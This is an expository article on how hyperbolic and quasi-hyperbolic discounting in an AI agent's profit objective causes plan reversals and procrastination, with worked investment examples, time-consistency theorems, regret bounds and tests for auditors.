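# Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting in AI profit objectives, and the plan reversals it causes

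## Profit objectives and ways of discounting future profit

Discounting means giving a sum of money less weight the later it arrives. An AI agent that runs part of a business needs a rule for this because most business decisions trade profit in one period against profit in another. For example, a firm that buys a machine earns less now to earn more later. The usual rule is exponential discounting, which reduces the weight by the same proportion for each further quarter of delay. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting reduce it by a large proportion for the first quarter and by smaller proportions for later ones. Psychologists and economists developed these two rules to describe how people and animals choose between earlier and later rewards. If a profit-maximising agent uses either rule and measures delay afresh from the time of each decision, it may settle on an investment plan and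 later drop it, even though it has learned nothing new.

### The objective as a weighted sum

Write $\pi_0$ for the profit a firm expects this quarter, $\pi_1$ for next quarter's, and so on. A discounted profit objective multiplies each of these by a weight and adds up the results:

$$V = D(0)\,\pi_0 + D(1)\,\pi_1 + D(2)\,\pi_2 + \dots$$

The discount function $D$ gives the weight of profit according to how far off it is. The agent calculates $V$ for each available plan and picks the plan with the largest $V$. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles every plan's total and leaves their ranking unchanged. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note this for reward-maximising agents in general in *Time Consistent Discounting*. By convention, $D(0) = 1$.

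Most of the theory concerns people deciding how much to consume, but Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, already allowed for a firm choosing a stream of profits. Consumption models usually assume diminishing returns within each period, so a person gains by spreading consumption out. But the sum above counts profit itself, so an agent maximising it has no built-in reason to prefer an even stream to an uneven one.

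### Three discount functions

The exponential function is

$$D(t) = \delta^t$$

with $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and $t$ the delay in quarters. The hyperbolic function is

$$D(t) = \frac{1}{1+\kappa t}$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means more impatience. The quasi-hyperbolic function gives the current quarter a weight of 1 and every later one

$$D(t) = \beta\,\delta^t, \qquad t \ge 1$$

with $\beta$ below 1. So it is an exponential curve with a one-off cut for anything that is not happening now, and that cut is what economists call present bias. The weights below use $\delta = 0.98$, $\beta = 0.7$ and $\kappa = 0.25$.

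| Delay in quarters | Exponential | Quasi-hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The curves are easier to compare by their discount rates from one quarter to the next. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, point out that any discount function can be expressed as a series of such rates. The exponential rate is about 2% a quarter at every delay. The quasi-hyperbolic rate is 46% for the first quarter and 2% from then on. The hyperbolic rate starts at 25% and falls to 12.5% after a year, 4.2% after five years and 2.3% after ten.

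With these parameters, the hyperbolic agent is less patient than its exponential counterpart over any horizon a firm is likely to plan for. Its discount rate drops below the exponential rate only after 45 quarters, and its discount weight stays below the exponential weight for about 48 years. People often describe hyperbolic discounters as short-sighted about the near future and far-sighted about the distant one, but the hyperbolic shape guarantees only that their impatience declines with delay.

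A steady profit of 1 per quarter for ever is worth 50 to the exponential agent and 35.3 to the quasi-hyperbolic one, but its value to the hyperbolic agent is infinite because the hyperbolic weights add up to infinity. Two plans that both yield steady profit for ever would therefore tie, even if one yields twice as much. Lattimore and Hutter describe two ways to fix this: raising the denominator $1+\kappa t$ to a power slightly above 1, or considering only settings where expected rewards fade over time. A firm can avoid the problem by using a finite planning horizon.

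The quasi-hyperbolic curve also depends on the length of a period, because the 30% cut applies to all profit due after the present period ends. If a period is a week, the agent applies the cut to profit due next month. If a period is a quarter, that profit may still fall within the present period and avoid the cut. A designer can restate an exponential or hyperbolic curve in weeks instead of quarters without changing the agent's preferences.

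Finance gives a separate reason for the exponential form. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, show that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate $i$ will discount exponentially when trading money between dates, with $\delta = 1/(1+i)$. A $\delta$ of 0.98 corresponds to interest of about 2% a quarter. This describes how the agent trades money and does not change the weights in its objective. Strotz had cautioned against confusing the two, since the market rate sets the terms on which a decision-maker will trade money at the margin, whatever their discount function.

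### Reported profit or cash paid to owners

"Profit" can mean the figure in the firm's accounts or the cash that reaches its owners. The two may add up to the same total over a project's life, but their timing differs, and a discount function weights each amount by when it arrives.

Suppose a machine costs 100 today and brings in 8 a quarter for the next 20 quarters, and the firm pays out whatever cash it does not spend. The owners receive 100 less this quarter and 8 more in each of the following 20. Accountants, however, spread the machine's cost over its working life at 5 a quarter, so the firm reports 3 of extra profit in each of the 20 quarters and no loss at the start. The undiscounted gain is 60 either way. The discounted gains are as follows.

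| Discount function | Counting cash paid to owners | Counting reported profit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | +30.3 | +48.9 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | −8.8 | +34.2 |
| Hyperbolic | −45.8 | +20.3 |

An agent that counts reported profit buys the machine under all three discount curves, while one that counts cash buys it only under the exponential curve. Reported profit does not show the up-front cost that deters a present-biased agent.

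Using reported profit as the target creates a different problem, because accounting choices can move profit from one quarter to another without moving any cash, for instance when a firm books a sale early. Shifting 100 of reported profit from next quarter into this one adds 2 to the exponential agent's objective, 20 to the hyperbolic agent's and about 31 to the quasi-hyperbolic agent's. Cash paid to owners is harder to shift in this way, and it corresponds more closely to consumption, the quantity the economic models weight.

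### Curves that restart and weights fixed by date

A table of weights doesn't specify how the agent will apply them when it decides again next quarter. The agent might measure delay from the new date and apply the table from the start, or it might keep the weight it first gave each calendar quarter.

Strotz used a glass of champagne on 26 September to illustrate the difference between discounting by delay and discounting by calendar date. He might value it according to how far away the day is, in which case its weight changes as the day approaches, or because 26 September is his birthday, in which case its weight stays the same. He argued that earlier theories had not separated the two because they treated the present date as fixed, which makes the distinction irrelevant.

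Let $k$ be the quarter in which the agent decides and $s$ the quarter in which profit arrives. With re-applied discounting, the weight is $D(s-k)$, which depends on the delay between them. Lattimore and Hutter call this a "sliding" discount function. With calendar-dated weights, the weight is $w(s)$, which does not depend on $k$.

An agent can re-apply the same hyperbolic curve from each new quarter, or use it once to set fixed weights for calendar dates. Seen from quarter 0, profit in quarter 5 counts for 0.89 as much as profit in quarter 4. When quarter 4 arrives, an agent that re-applies the curve gives quarter 5 only 0.80 of quarter 4's weight, while an agent with calendar-dated weights still uses 0.89. The agent with calendar-dated weights becomes steadily more patient. By quarter 40 it gives the next quarter 0.98 of the current one's weight, while the agent that re-applies the curve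 uses 0.80 in every quarter. Re-applying a quasi-hyperbolic curve in quarter 4 lowers the ratio from 0.98 to 0.69. With an exponential curve, the ratio is 0.98 from every quarter, which is why only exponential curves can be re-applied without causing reversals.

When discount weights are attached to calendar dates, they are time-consistent whatever their shape, meaning that the plan the agent judges best today is still the one it judges best later, absent new information. Lattimore and Hutter compare two agents. One gives equal weight to each of the next $H$ periods and none to anything later. The other gives equal weight to every period up to a fixed final date and none to anything after it. If the first agent's $H$ periods initially end on that date, both agents start with the same weights. The first agent can still reverse its plans because its window moves forward each period, while the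 second agent keeps to its plan. In a firm, the first objective would be "maximise profit over the coming eight quarters", renewed every quarter, and the second would be "maximise profit up to the end of 2028".

An agent that discounts exponentially can also reverse its plans if its discount rate changes. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who discounts at one constant rate today and at a different constant rate tomorrow. Both curves are exponential, but the plans still conflict. So calling an agent's discounting "hyperbolic" does not settle whether it will reverse its plans. The designer also has to specify the date from which the agent measures delay.

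### Where the curves came from

Samuelson set out the exponentially weighted sum in 1937, in a short paper that was mainly about measuring utility and dealt with choice over time only indirectly, according to Fiévet (2022) in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Frederick and colleagues recount that economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest. In the mid-1950s Strotz asked whether someone free to reconsider would stick to the plan that maximises the sum, and found that in general only a constant discount rate ensures this. The hyperbola came from psychologists, who fitted it to experiments on animals and later on people; Frederick and colleagues trace the form $1/(1+\kappa t)$ to Herrnstein in 1981 and Mazur in 1987. Phelps and Pollak (1968)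 introduced the quasi-hyperbolic weights in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, to model altruism between generations. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied them to the conflict between one person's present and future selves and named them. He chose them because they imitate the main feature of the hyperbola while keeping most of the mathematical convenience of the exponential.

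### A hyperbola is an average of exponentials

The hyperbolic and exponential curves have a closer relationship than the table suggests:

$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa t} = \int_0^1 \gamma^{\kappa t}\, d\gamma$$

The integral of $\gamma^{\kappa t}$ over $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 is $1/(1+\kappa t)$, because the antiderivative $\gamma^{\kappa t+1}/(\kappa t+1)$ equals $1/(1+\kappa t)$ at $\gamma = 1$ and 0 at $\gamma = 0$. For any fixed $\gamma$, $\gamma^{\kappa t}$ is an exponential curve with a discount factor of $\gamma^{\kappa}$ per quarter. When $\kappa$ is 0.25, that factor compounds to $\gamma$ over four quarters, so $\gamma$ is a yearly discount factor. The hyperbolic curve in the table is therefore the unweighted average of the exponential curves for every yearly factor from 0 to 1. At 20 quarters, or five years, the average of $\gamma^5$ is 1/6, shown as 0.17 in the table.

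An example with two discount curves shows why averaging makes the discount rate fall over time. Suppose one curve has a yearly factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. Their average falls to 0.70 of its starting value over the first year, but between years 10 and 11 it falls only to 0.90 of its previous value. By then the 0.5 curve is close to zero, so the average falls at almost the same rate as the 0.9 curve.

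In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) apply the identity to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect reward. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms compute the value of a situation as the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next situation, which works only for exponential weights. Their agent learns several exponential values at once, one per discount factor, and approximates a hyperbolic value with a weighted sum of them.

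They also repeat Sozou's (1998) argument for why an agent might want to discount hyperbolically. Suppose an agent faces a constant risk per period of not surviving to collect its reward. It should discount exponentially if it knows the risk, but if it doesn't, and its uncertainty about the risk follows an exponential distribution, its chance of surviving $t$ periods is $1/(1+\kappa t)$. A firm that faces an unknown risk of closing fits this description fairly well.

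But this argument supports less than it seems to. A firm that has lasted $s$ quarters has evidence that its risk is low. Its chance of lasting another $t$ is then

$$\frac{1+\kappa s}{1+\kappa(s+t)}$$

and this is the calendar-dated hyperbola, rescaled so that the present has weight 1. An agent that updates properly on its own survival has no grounds for restarting the curve. Restarting would make sense only if the firm drew a fresh unknown risk each time it made a decision.

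### How such a curve could enter an AI agent

A designer may choose a non-exponential discount curve deliberately, as Fedus and colleagues did. In a simple test world with an unknown hazard, their agent's estimates of each path's value had a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best agent with a single exponential discount factor. The agent in that test makes one decision and then follows its path to the end, so the result doesn't show how it would behave if it could reconsider. A designer can also choose such a curve without noticing. For example, an instruction to maximise profit over the coming eight quarters, renewed each quarter, applies a non-exponential curve afresh each time.

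Training may produce time-inconsistent discounting. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if the preferences of an artificial general intelligence (a system with broadly human-level abilities) emerge unpredictably from its code, they will "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But training does not pick discount functions at random, and an agent that learned from human choices or quarterly targets would have more specific reasons to discount in one way or another. Measurements of actual systems are a better guide to how they discount than the number of possible discount functions that are time-inconsistent.

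The curve may also come from combining the preferences of several owners. If each owner discounts exponentially but at a different rate, their averaged weights still have a declining rate, for the reason given in the two-curve example. The agent can therefore reverse its plans when it restarts even if none of the owners is present-biased.

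## How an investment plan comes to be reversed

In quarter 0, an agent that manages a firm's equipment is considering an upgrade that costs 100 in quarter 1 and brings in 120 in quarter 3. The agent charges the 100 against profit in the quarter the firm pays it, and the firm cannot borrow to spread the cost. The agent uses quasi-hyperbolic weights with $\beta = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.98$, and re-applies them every quarter.

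From quarter 0 both amounts lie in the future, so the 30% cut applies to both:

$$0.7\,(-100 \times 0.98 + 120 \times 0.98^3) = +10.5$$

The total is positive and the agent schedules the upgrade. A quarter later the 100 is due at once and counts in full, while the cut still applies to the 120:

$$-100 + 0.7 \times 0.98^2 \times 120 = -19.3$$

The agent cancels the investment in quarter 1, even though the cost, return and dates are exactly what it expected in quarter 0. Only the weight it gives profit in quarter 3 relative to profit in quarter 1 has changed, from 0.96 in quarter 0 to 0.67 in quarter 1.

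An agent that discounts exponentially values the same project at +14.9 in quarter 0 and +15.2 in quarter 1, and goes ahead with it. The value rises slightly because the whole project is one quarter closer.

Strotz described the same reversal in people. A person can abandon yesterday's plan without any unexpected change in his tastes or his knowledge of the future, because his discount function has moved forward in time. If he reconsiders at every date, he carries out only the first part of each plan.

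By the agent's own reckoning in quarter 0, the cancellation costs it 10.5. It can also waste money outright. Suppose the upgrade needs a survey that costs 5 in quarter 0. The agent pays for the survey, since the project is still worth +5.5 after the expense, and then cancels the upgrade in quarter 1. The firm has spent 5 and has nothing to show for it, which is worse than never considering the upgrade under any of the three discount curves. (An agent that foresaw the cancellation would not buy the survey. The agents in this section all expect to follow their own plans.)

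### Which projects are at risk

Take a project that costs $c$ in some future quarter and returns $R$ after a further $n$ quarters. While the cost is still $m$ quarters away, the quasi-hyperbolic agent values the project at

$$\beta\,\delta^m\,(-c + \delta^n R)$$

which is positive when $R$ exceeds $c/\delta^n$. The factor $\beta$ multiplies everything and so has no effect on the sign. When the cost falls due, the value becomes $-c + \beta\,\delta^n R$, which is negative when $R$ is below $c/(\beta\,\delta^n)$. The agent therefore plans the project and later cancels it whenever

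$$\frac{c}{\delta^n} < R < \frac{c}{\beta\,\delta^n}$$

For the upgrade, this reversal band runs from 104 to 149. The agent never schedules an upgrade that returns less than 104, and it carries out any that returns more than 149. The upper limit is always $1/\beta$ times the lower one, which is 1.43 times in this example.

| Quarters from cost to return | Return needed to plan (cost 100) | Return needed to go ahead | Same, as a rate per quarter |
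|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 146 | 46% |
| 2 | 104 | 149 | 22% |
| 4 | 108 | 155 | 12% |
| 20 | 150 | 214 | 3.9% |

The return needed to plan a project is about 2% a quarter in every row. Measured by rate of return, the band is widest for quick projects, because the 30% cut from present bias applies only once, however long the agent has to wait. A long project has more quarters of growth to make up for it.

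The same reasoning covers projects with several receipts. The agent reverses its plan if the later receipts, discounted to the date of the cost at the exponential rate, total between $c$ and $c/\beta$. For a cost of 100, that range is 100 to 143. The machine in the earlier comparison of cash and reported profit cost 100 and brought in 8 a quarter for 20 quarters. Its discounted receipts total 130, which is within the range. The quasi-hyperbolic agent values buying the machine today at −8.8 and refuses, but it values buying it next quarter at +20.8 and would schedule the purchase.

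### The licence sale

A hyperbolic agent reverses its plans at a different time from a quasi-hyperbolic agent. Suppose the firm can sell a licence for 100 in quarter 8 or for 130 in quarter 10. With $\kappa = 0.25$, the agent values the two sales as follows.

| Quarter of decision | 100 in quarter 8 | 130 in quarter 10 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 37.1 | Wait |
| 4 | 50.0 | 52.0 | Wait |
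| 5 | 57.1 | 57.8 | Wait |
| 6 | 66.7 | 65.0 | Sell early |
| 7 | 80.0 | 74.3 | Sell early |
| 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 | Sell early |

The agent prefers to wait until quarter 5 and prefers the early sale from quarter 6, two quarters before any money is due.

To see why the switch comes there, call the delay until the earlier payment $d$. For each quarter of further waiting, the hyperbolic agent demands an extra payment equal to a fraction $\kappa/(1+\kappa d)$ of the earlier sum. That fraction is 8% when the earlier payment is eight quarters away, 14% at three quarters and 17% at two. The licence offers 30 extra for two quarters of waiting, or 15% a quarter, which is enough at three quarters' distance and too little at two. If a choice offers an extra fraction $g$ per quarter, the agent is indifferent at a delay of

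$$d^* = \frac{1}{g} - \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

For the licence, this is 6.67 − 4 = 2.67 quarters before the earlier payment. If $g$ is larger than $\kappa$, the result is negative and the agent never switches.

The formula gives $d^* = 6$ for the upgrade, which offers 10% a quarter, so the hyperbolic agent approves it only when the cost is more than six quarters away. At quarter 0 the cost is one quarter away, so the agent values the project at −11.4 and never plans it. If the firm had scheduled the upgrade ten quarters ahead, the agent would have approved it and then rejected it with five quarters still to go.

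In each quarter through quarter 7, a quasi-hyperbolic agent with the licence to sell prefers waiting for the 130 to taking the 100. In quarter 8 the 100 becomes immediate and the agent values the 130 at only 87.4, so it takes the 100. The exponential agent waits for the 130 throughout.

These differences matter if the firm has to sign a contract in advance. If it must sign by quarter 5, all three agents choose the later sale. If it signs in quarter 6 or 7, only the hyperbolic agent sells early. If it can wait until quarter 8, the quasi-hyperbolic agent also sells early. A quasi-hyperbolic agent may reverse its plan only in the period when a cost or payoff becomes immediate, while a hyperbolic agent may do so earlier. Anyone who knows $\kappa$ and the terms of the choice can calculate when the hyperbolic agent's reversal would happen.

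### Which weights rule out reversals

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, settle which weights are safe in general. They allow an agent to use a different list of weights at every decision date. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that the agent gives in quarter $k$ to profit in quarter $t$. They call a set of weights time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the plans that are best by one date's weights are also best by any other date's. Their theorem is that this holds exactly when, for every $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

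$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^0_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

Every later list of weights must be a multiple of the first one, over the quarters that remain.

Such weights cause no reversals because only relative weights affect the ranking of plans. Lattimore and Hutter prove the converse by constructing a choice that the agent will reverse under any other weights. If a later list of weights is not a multiple of the first, the relative weight of two dates must have changed. The agent is offered a smaller reward at the earlier date or a larger one at the later date, with the ratio of the smaller reward to the larger set halfway between the old relative weight and the new one. For the quasi-hyperbolic agent, the weight of quarter 3 relative to quarter 1 falls from 0.96 to 0.67, and the halfway point is 0.82, so the choice is between 82 in quarter 1 and 100 in quarter 3. The agent prefers the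 100 in quarter 0 but takes the 82 in quarter 1.

The theorem covers all possible environments, so an agent with inconsistent weights need not reverse its plans in a particular firm. It will keep to them if the old and new relative weights favor the same option in every choice the firm faces.

Strotz's result about re-applied curves follows in a few lines. If the agent re-applies a curve $D$, then in quarter 1 it gives quarter $t$ the weight $D(t-1)$, whereas in quarter 0 it gave it $D(t)$. The theorem requires a single number $\alpha$ with

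$$D(t-1) = \alpha\, D(t) \quad \text{for every } t \ge 1$$

Since $D(0) = 1$, setting $t = 1$ gives $D(1) = 1/\alpha$. Setting $t = 2$ gives $D(2) = D(1)/\alpha = 1/\alpha^2$, and in general $D(t) = (1/\alpha)^t$. The exponential curve with $\delta = 1/\alpha$ is therefore the only one that meets the condition. Strotz derived this result in continuous time, using calculus.

The ratio $D(t-1)/D(t)$, which is 1 plus the quarterly discount rate, also explains why the two non-exponential agents reverse their plans at different times. The quasi-hyperbolic rate is constant after the first quarter, so the relative weights of two quarters change only when one of them becomes the present. The hyperbolic rate falls with every quarter of delay, so the relative weights change a little every quarter, and a plan can reverse well before any of the money is due.

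Calendar-dated weights of any shape satisfy the theorem with $\alpha_k = 1$. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, apart from scaling, all time-consistent weights are of this kind. Even the re-applied exponential curve is equivalent to a fixed list of calendar weights that the agent rescales each quarter.

### Putting a decision off for ever

The upgrade and the licence both have fixed dates. An agent that can choose when to act may never act at all, as an example from Lattimore and Hutter shows. The agent can collect one reward, at any step it likes. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, always growing but never reaching 1. At every step, the agent gives equal weight to the current step and the next one and ignores everything after that. At the first step it prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. At the second step it prefers 3/4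 at the next step to 2/3 now, so it waits again. It waits forever and earns zero.

An exponential agent with $\delta = 0.98$ plans to take the seventh reward, 7/8, and does so. Waiting for the eighth would raise the reward by 1.6% but reduce its discount weight by 2%. The quasi-hyperbolic agent also initially plans to take the seventh reward, but at the second step it abandons that plan and takes 2/3.

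A profit target that covers a rolling window has the same flaw as the two-step agent. Suppose an agent has the earlier target of maximising profit over the coming eight quarters, and the firm owns an idle warehouse that it could sell for 100 today, with the price rising by 1 each quarter. The agent plans to sell in the last quarter of its window, seven quarters away, because the price is highest then. Each quarter the window moves forward and the planned sale moves with it, so the agent never sells. An agent told instead to maximise profit up to the end of 2028 sells in the last quarter of that year.

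Rolling windows can also produce reversals in favour of a project. With a three-quarter window, an agent evaluating the upgrade in quarter 0 counts the cost in quarter 1 but not the return in quarter 3, so it rejects the upgrade. In quarter 1 the window includes the return, and the agent approves the upgrade at +20.

Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom have serious problems of this kind, presumably because most strategic games do not have rewards arranged like those in their example. This is less reassuring for a firm, because businesses quite often have assets that slowly gain value before they are sold, or products that would be slightly better after another quarter's work.

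The quasi-hyperbolic agent can also get stuck if the upgrade may start in any quarter. In every quarter, starting now is worth −19.3 and starting next quarter is worth +10.5, so the agent always plans to start next quarter. Waiting one quarter cuts the weight on the cost of 100 from 1 to 0.69, which improves the total by 31.4, and reduces the weight on the return by only 2%. The freedom to wait therefore widens the reversal band enormously, since the return would have to exceed about 2,335 before the agent preferred to start at once. The band of 104 to 149 applies only to projects that the firm must do on schedule or not at all.

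In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) produced this kind of procrastination in software. Their simulated agent knew its environment perfectly and planned ahead by sampling possible futures. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or continue along a route that gave 1,000 after six steps. Exponential agents never departed from the plan they had made one step earlier. Of the hyperbolic agents, tested with eleven values of $\kappa$ between 1 and 3, only the one with $\kappa = 1.8$ reversed its plan, and it did so 200 times. At every step it planned to take the 4 once more and then set off on the long route. It collected a total reward of 792, whereas the long route would have given it 33,000.

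There is little reason to trust the value 1.8. Under the formula printed in the paper, setting off on the long route at once scores best at every $\kappa$ tested. A higher $\kappa$ should also make an agent less patient, yet the paper's agent became patient above 1.8. The program probably weighted delay differently from the formula, or its sampling was too rough to find the best plan. The run shows that a planning agent with full information can procrastinate indefinitely, but it doesn't show which values of $\kappa$ are dangerous.

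### How much slightly inconsistent weights can cost

Real software may miss exact proportionality because of something as minor as rounding. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small departures do only limited damage. They measure the damage as regret: the value of the agent's original best plan minus the value of what it ends up doing as it re-plans, both by the weights it used at the start. If the profit in each period lies between 0 and 1, then

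$$\text{regret} \le \varepsilon + \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \Delta_{k,k+1}, \qquad \Delta_{k,k+1} = \sum_{t \ge k+1} \left| d^k_t - d^{k+1}_t \right|$$

Here $\Delta_{k,k+1}$ is the total change in the weights between one decision date and the next, and $T$ is a date late enough that everything after it is worth at most $\varepsilon$ to the original agent. The regret is at most the sum of these changes plus $\varepsilon$.

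The lists of weights need to be on a common scale before anyone applies the formula. An exponential agent that resets its current weight to 1 every quarter changes its weights by a total of 1 each time, so the bound grows without limit even though the agent never reverses a plan. Rescaling the lists so that each calendar date keeps the same weight reduces both the changes and the bound to zero.

After the same rescaling, the quasi-hyperbolic agent changes only one weight each quarter, the weight on the quarter that has just become the present. Over all future quarters, these changes add up to $0.3 \times 49 = 14.7$, so the agent's regret is at most 14.7 times the gap between the best and worst possible quarterly profit. The largest conceivable regret is 35.3 times that gap. With $\beta$ at 0.99, the bound drops to 0.49 times the gap.

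For most projects the bound is very loose. Dropping the upgrade costs the agent 10.5 by its quarter-0 weights, but the bound on its regret is more than 3,200, given the gap of 220 between a profit of 120 and a loss of 100. However, Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the regret gets arbitrarily close to the bound, so a general guarantee based on the same distances could not be much tighter.

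The bound also applies to an agent that has consistent weights but can calculate only a fixed number of steps ahead. The agent's possible regret shrinks towards zero as the lookahead grows, so the bound is more reassuring for a program that looks far ahead than at the horizons firms use. With exponential weights at 2% a quarter and a lookahead of eight quarters, the bound is about 6, while the most the agent could earn within the window is about 7.5. The bound falls below 1 only when the lookahead reaches roughly 190 quarters.

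### Telling a reversal from a justified change of mind

An agent may have a good reason to cancel an upgrade, such as a fall in demand or a rise in a supplier's prices. Holding the information fixed and varying only the decision date shows whether a cancellation is a plan reversal. The table does this for the quasi-hyperbolic agent, with three forecasts of what the upgrade will bring in.

| Forecast return | Value from quarter 0 | Value from quarter 1 |
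|---|---|---|
| 120 | +10.5 | −19.3 |
| 115 | +7.2 | −22.7 |
| 103 | −0.7 | −30.8 |

Suppose the forecast drops from 120 to 103 in quarter 1 and the agent cancels. An exponential agent would cancel too. The change of mind is justified, because the agent would have turned the project down in quarter 0 if it had known the forecast would drop to 103.

Now suppose the forecast drops only to 115. The agent cancels again, but the lower forecast made no difference to the decision, because the agent would still have scheduled the upgrade in quarter 0 with a forecast of 115 and would still have cancelled it in quarter 1 with the old forecast of 120. An auditor who asked only whether anything had changed would mistake the cancellation for a sensible response to bad news.

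An auditor may be able to run the test directly on a software agent by giving it the information from quarter 1 and telling it to weigh profits as of quarter 0. This works if the auditor can set the decision date separately from the information.

When the future is uncertain, the auditor needs to know what the original plan prescribed for the events that happened. Lattimore and Hutter define a plan as a policy, which specifies an action for every possible history. If the plan was to go ahead with the upgrade unless the forecast fell below 110, an agent that cancels at 115 has reversed its plan, while cancelling at 103 would have followed it.

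The auditor also has to compare each action with plans made well before it. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan made one step before, and they acknowledge that this can miss conflicts with older plans. Their test would miss the licence sale, because when the hyperbolic agent sells in quarter 8, it follows its plan from quarter 7. The auditor would find the reversal only by comparing the sale with a plan from quarter 5 or earlier.

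An agent's answers on a single day predict plan reversals only if the agent will apply the same discount curve by delay at later dates, a property called time invariance. Suppose an agent is asked on one day whether it prefers 100 now or 130 in two quarters, and whether it prefers 100 in eight quarters or 130 in ten. Economists call preferences stationary if the answer stays the same when both payments move equally far into the future. A hyperbolic agent fails this test, but so does an agent whose hyperbolic weights are tied to calendar dates, and that agent never reverses a plan. Millner (2018) stresses that time consistency does not require time invariance.

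Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested time consistency and stationarity separately by having people choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. At least half of his subjects made time-consistent choices, but only three-quarters of those subjects had stationary preferences. About half of the subjects whose choices were inconsistent also had stationary preferences. Questions asked on a single day would therefore have wrongly flagged some consistent subjects and missed many inconsistent ones. If the same holds for AI agents, a tester has to question them at more than one decision date.

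A confirmed reversal does not prove that the discount curve caused it. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, a 2024 paper on when to stop a process, lists other causes, including objectives that reward average profit and penalise its variance. An agent with such an objective might plan to give up some profit if a large order arrives, because this would narrow the gap between its good and bad outcomes. Once the order arrives, the bad outcome is no longer possible, so the agent has no reason to give up the profit and drops that part of the plan, even if it discounts exponentially.

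## Agents that do and do not foresee their own reversals

The agents in the examples so far all planned as if they would later carry out their current intentions. Economists call such agents naive. A sophisticated agent has the same discount weights but correctly predicts how it will choose at each later date and plans around those choices. It can still reconsider every quarter, so foresight changes what it expects itself to do but not its preferences.

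### A project that always looks better next quarter

Suppose a firm can pay 100 once, in any quarter it chooses, to rewire a plant and save 20 in every quarter after that, forever. Discounted at the exponential rate, the savings are worth 980 when the firm pays, so the project's net value is 880. The quasi-hyperbolic agent values doing the work immediately at $-100 + 0.7 \times 980 = 586$, and doing it $k$ quarters from now at $0.7 \times 0.98^k \times 880$.

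| When the firm pays | Exponential value | Quasi-hyperbolic value |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 880 | 586 |
| In 1 quarter | 862 | 604 |
| In 2 quarters | 845 | 592 |
| In 3 quarters | 828 | 580 |

The exponential agent invests at once. The naive quasi-hyperbolic agent plans to invest next quarter, because its objective is 604 if it waits and 586 if it invests now. It postpones again every quarter, each time for a gain of only 18, and so forgoes the whole project, just as it never began the upgrade that could start in any quarter.

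A sophisticated agent foresees whether its later self will postpone the project again, so it judges a postponement by the total delay it expects. It would accept a delay of one or two quarters, but a delay of three is worth 580, less than the 586 from paying now. It therefore never delays the project by more than two quarters.

The hyperbolic agent behaves similarly. Its totals are infinite, but the difference between the totals for two starting dates is finite. Waiting one quarter reduces the weighted cost by 20 and loses one saving with a weighted value of 16, a net gain of 4. A naive hyperbolic agent therefore postpones forever, and a sophisticated one tolerates a delay of up to three quarters.

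### Planning as a game between successive selves

To predict what a sophisticated agent will do, theorists treat the agent in each quarter as a separate player, or self. Each self chooses the action for its own quarter and ranks outcomes by its own weights. If the game has a last quarter, theorists can solve it by backward induction. They find the last self's best choice, then the previous self's best choice given that one, and so on back to the present.

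Suppose the contractor's offer for the rewiring expires after quarter 8. The self in quarter 8 invests because it would otherwise lose the project. The self in quarter 7 waits, since investment will follow one quarter later. The self in quarter 6 also waits, because it prefers a two-quarter delay to paying now. The self in quarter 5 would face a three-quarter delay, which is worse than investing immediately, so it would invest. By the same reasoning, the self in quarter 2 would invest, and the earlier selves wait for it, so the firm invests in quarter 2. If the offer runs to quarter 9 instead, the investing quarters are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the firm invests at once.

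A plan of this kind is an equilibrium plan, meaning that no self gains by departing from it at its own date, given what the other selves do. Game theorists call it subgame-perfect, and the term requires this to hold in every situation the agent could reach, including those the plan avoids.

Backward induction needs a last quarter to start from, and a firm may have none. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium plan still exists, for any set of weights, if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and the expected value of the distant future approaches zero. Hyperbolic weights meet the last condition only if rewards themselves fade. The proof cuts off all reward after some date, solves the shortened game backwards, and then moves the cut-off later and later. The resulting plans may not converge, but some subsequence of them always does, and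 its limit is an equilibrium of the endless game. The rewiring offer shows a similar pattern. With expiry dates of 8, 9 and 10, the agent invests in quarters 2, 0 and 1 respectively, but the plans for expiry dates of 9, 12, 15 and so on all include investing in quarters 0, 3, 6 and 9.

With no expiry date, each of three schedules is an equilibrium. The agent may treat quarters 0, 3, 6 and so on as the investing quarters, or 1, 4, 7 and so on, or 2, 5, 8 and so on. In an investing quarter, the current self invests because refusing would mean waiting three quarters. In any other quarter it waits, because the next investing quarter is at most two quarters away. "Never invest" is not an equilibrium, because any self would gain 586 by investing.

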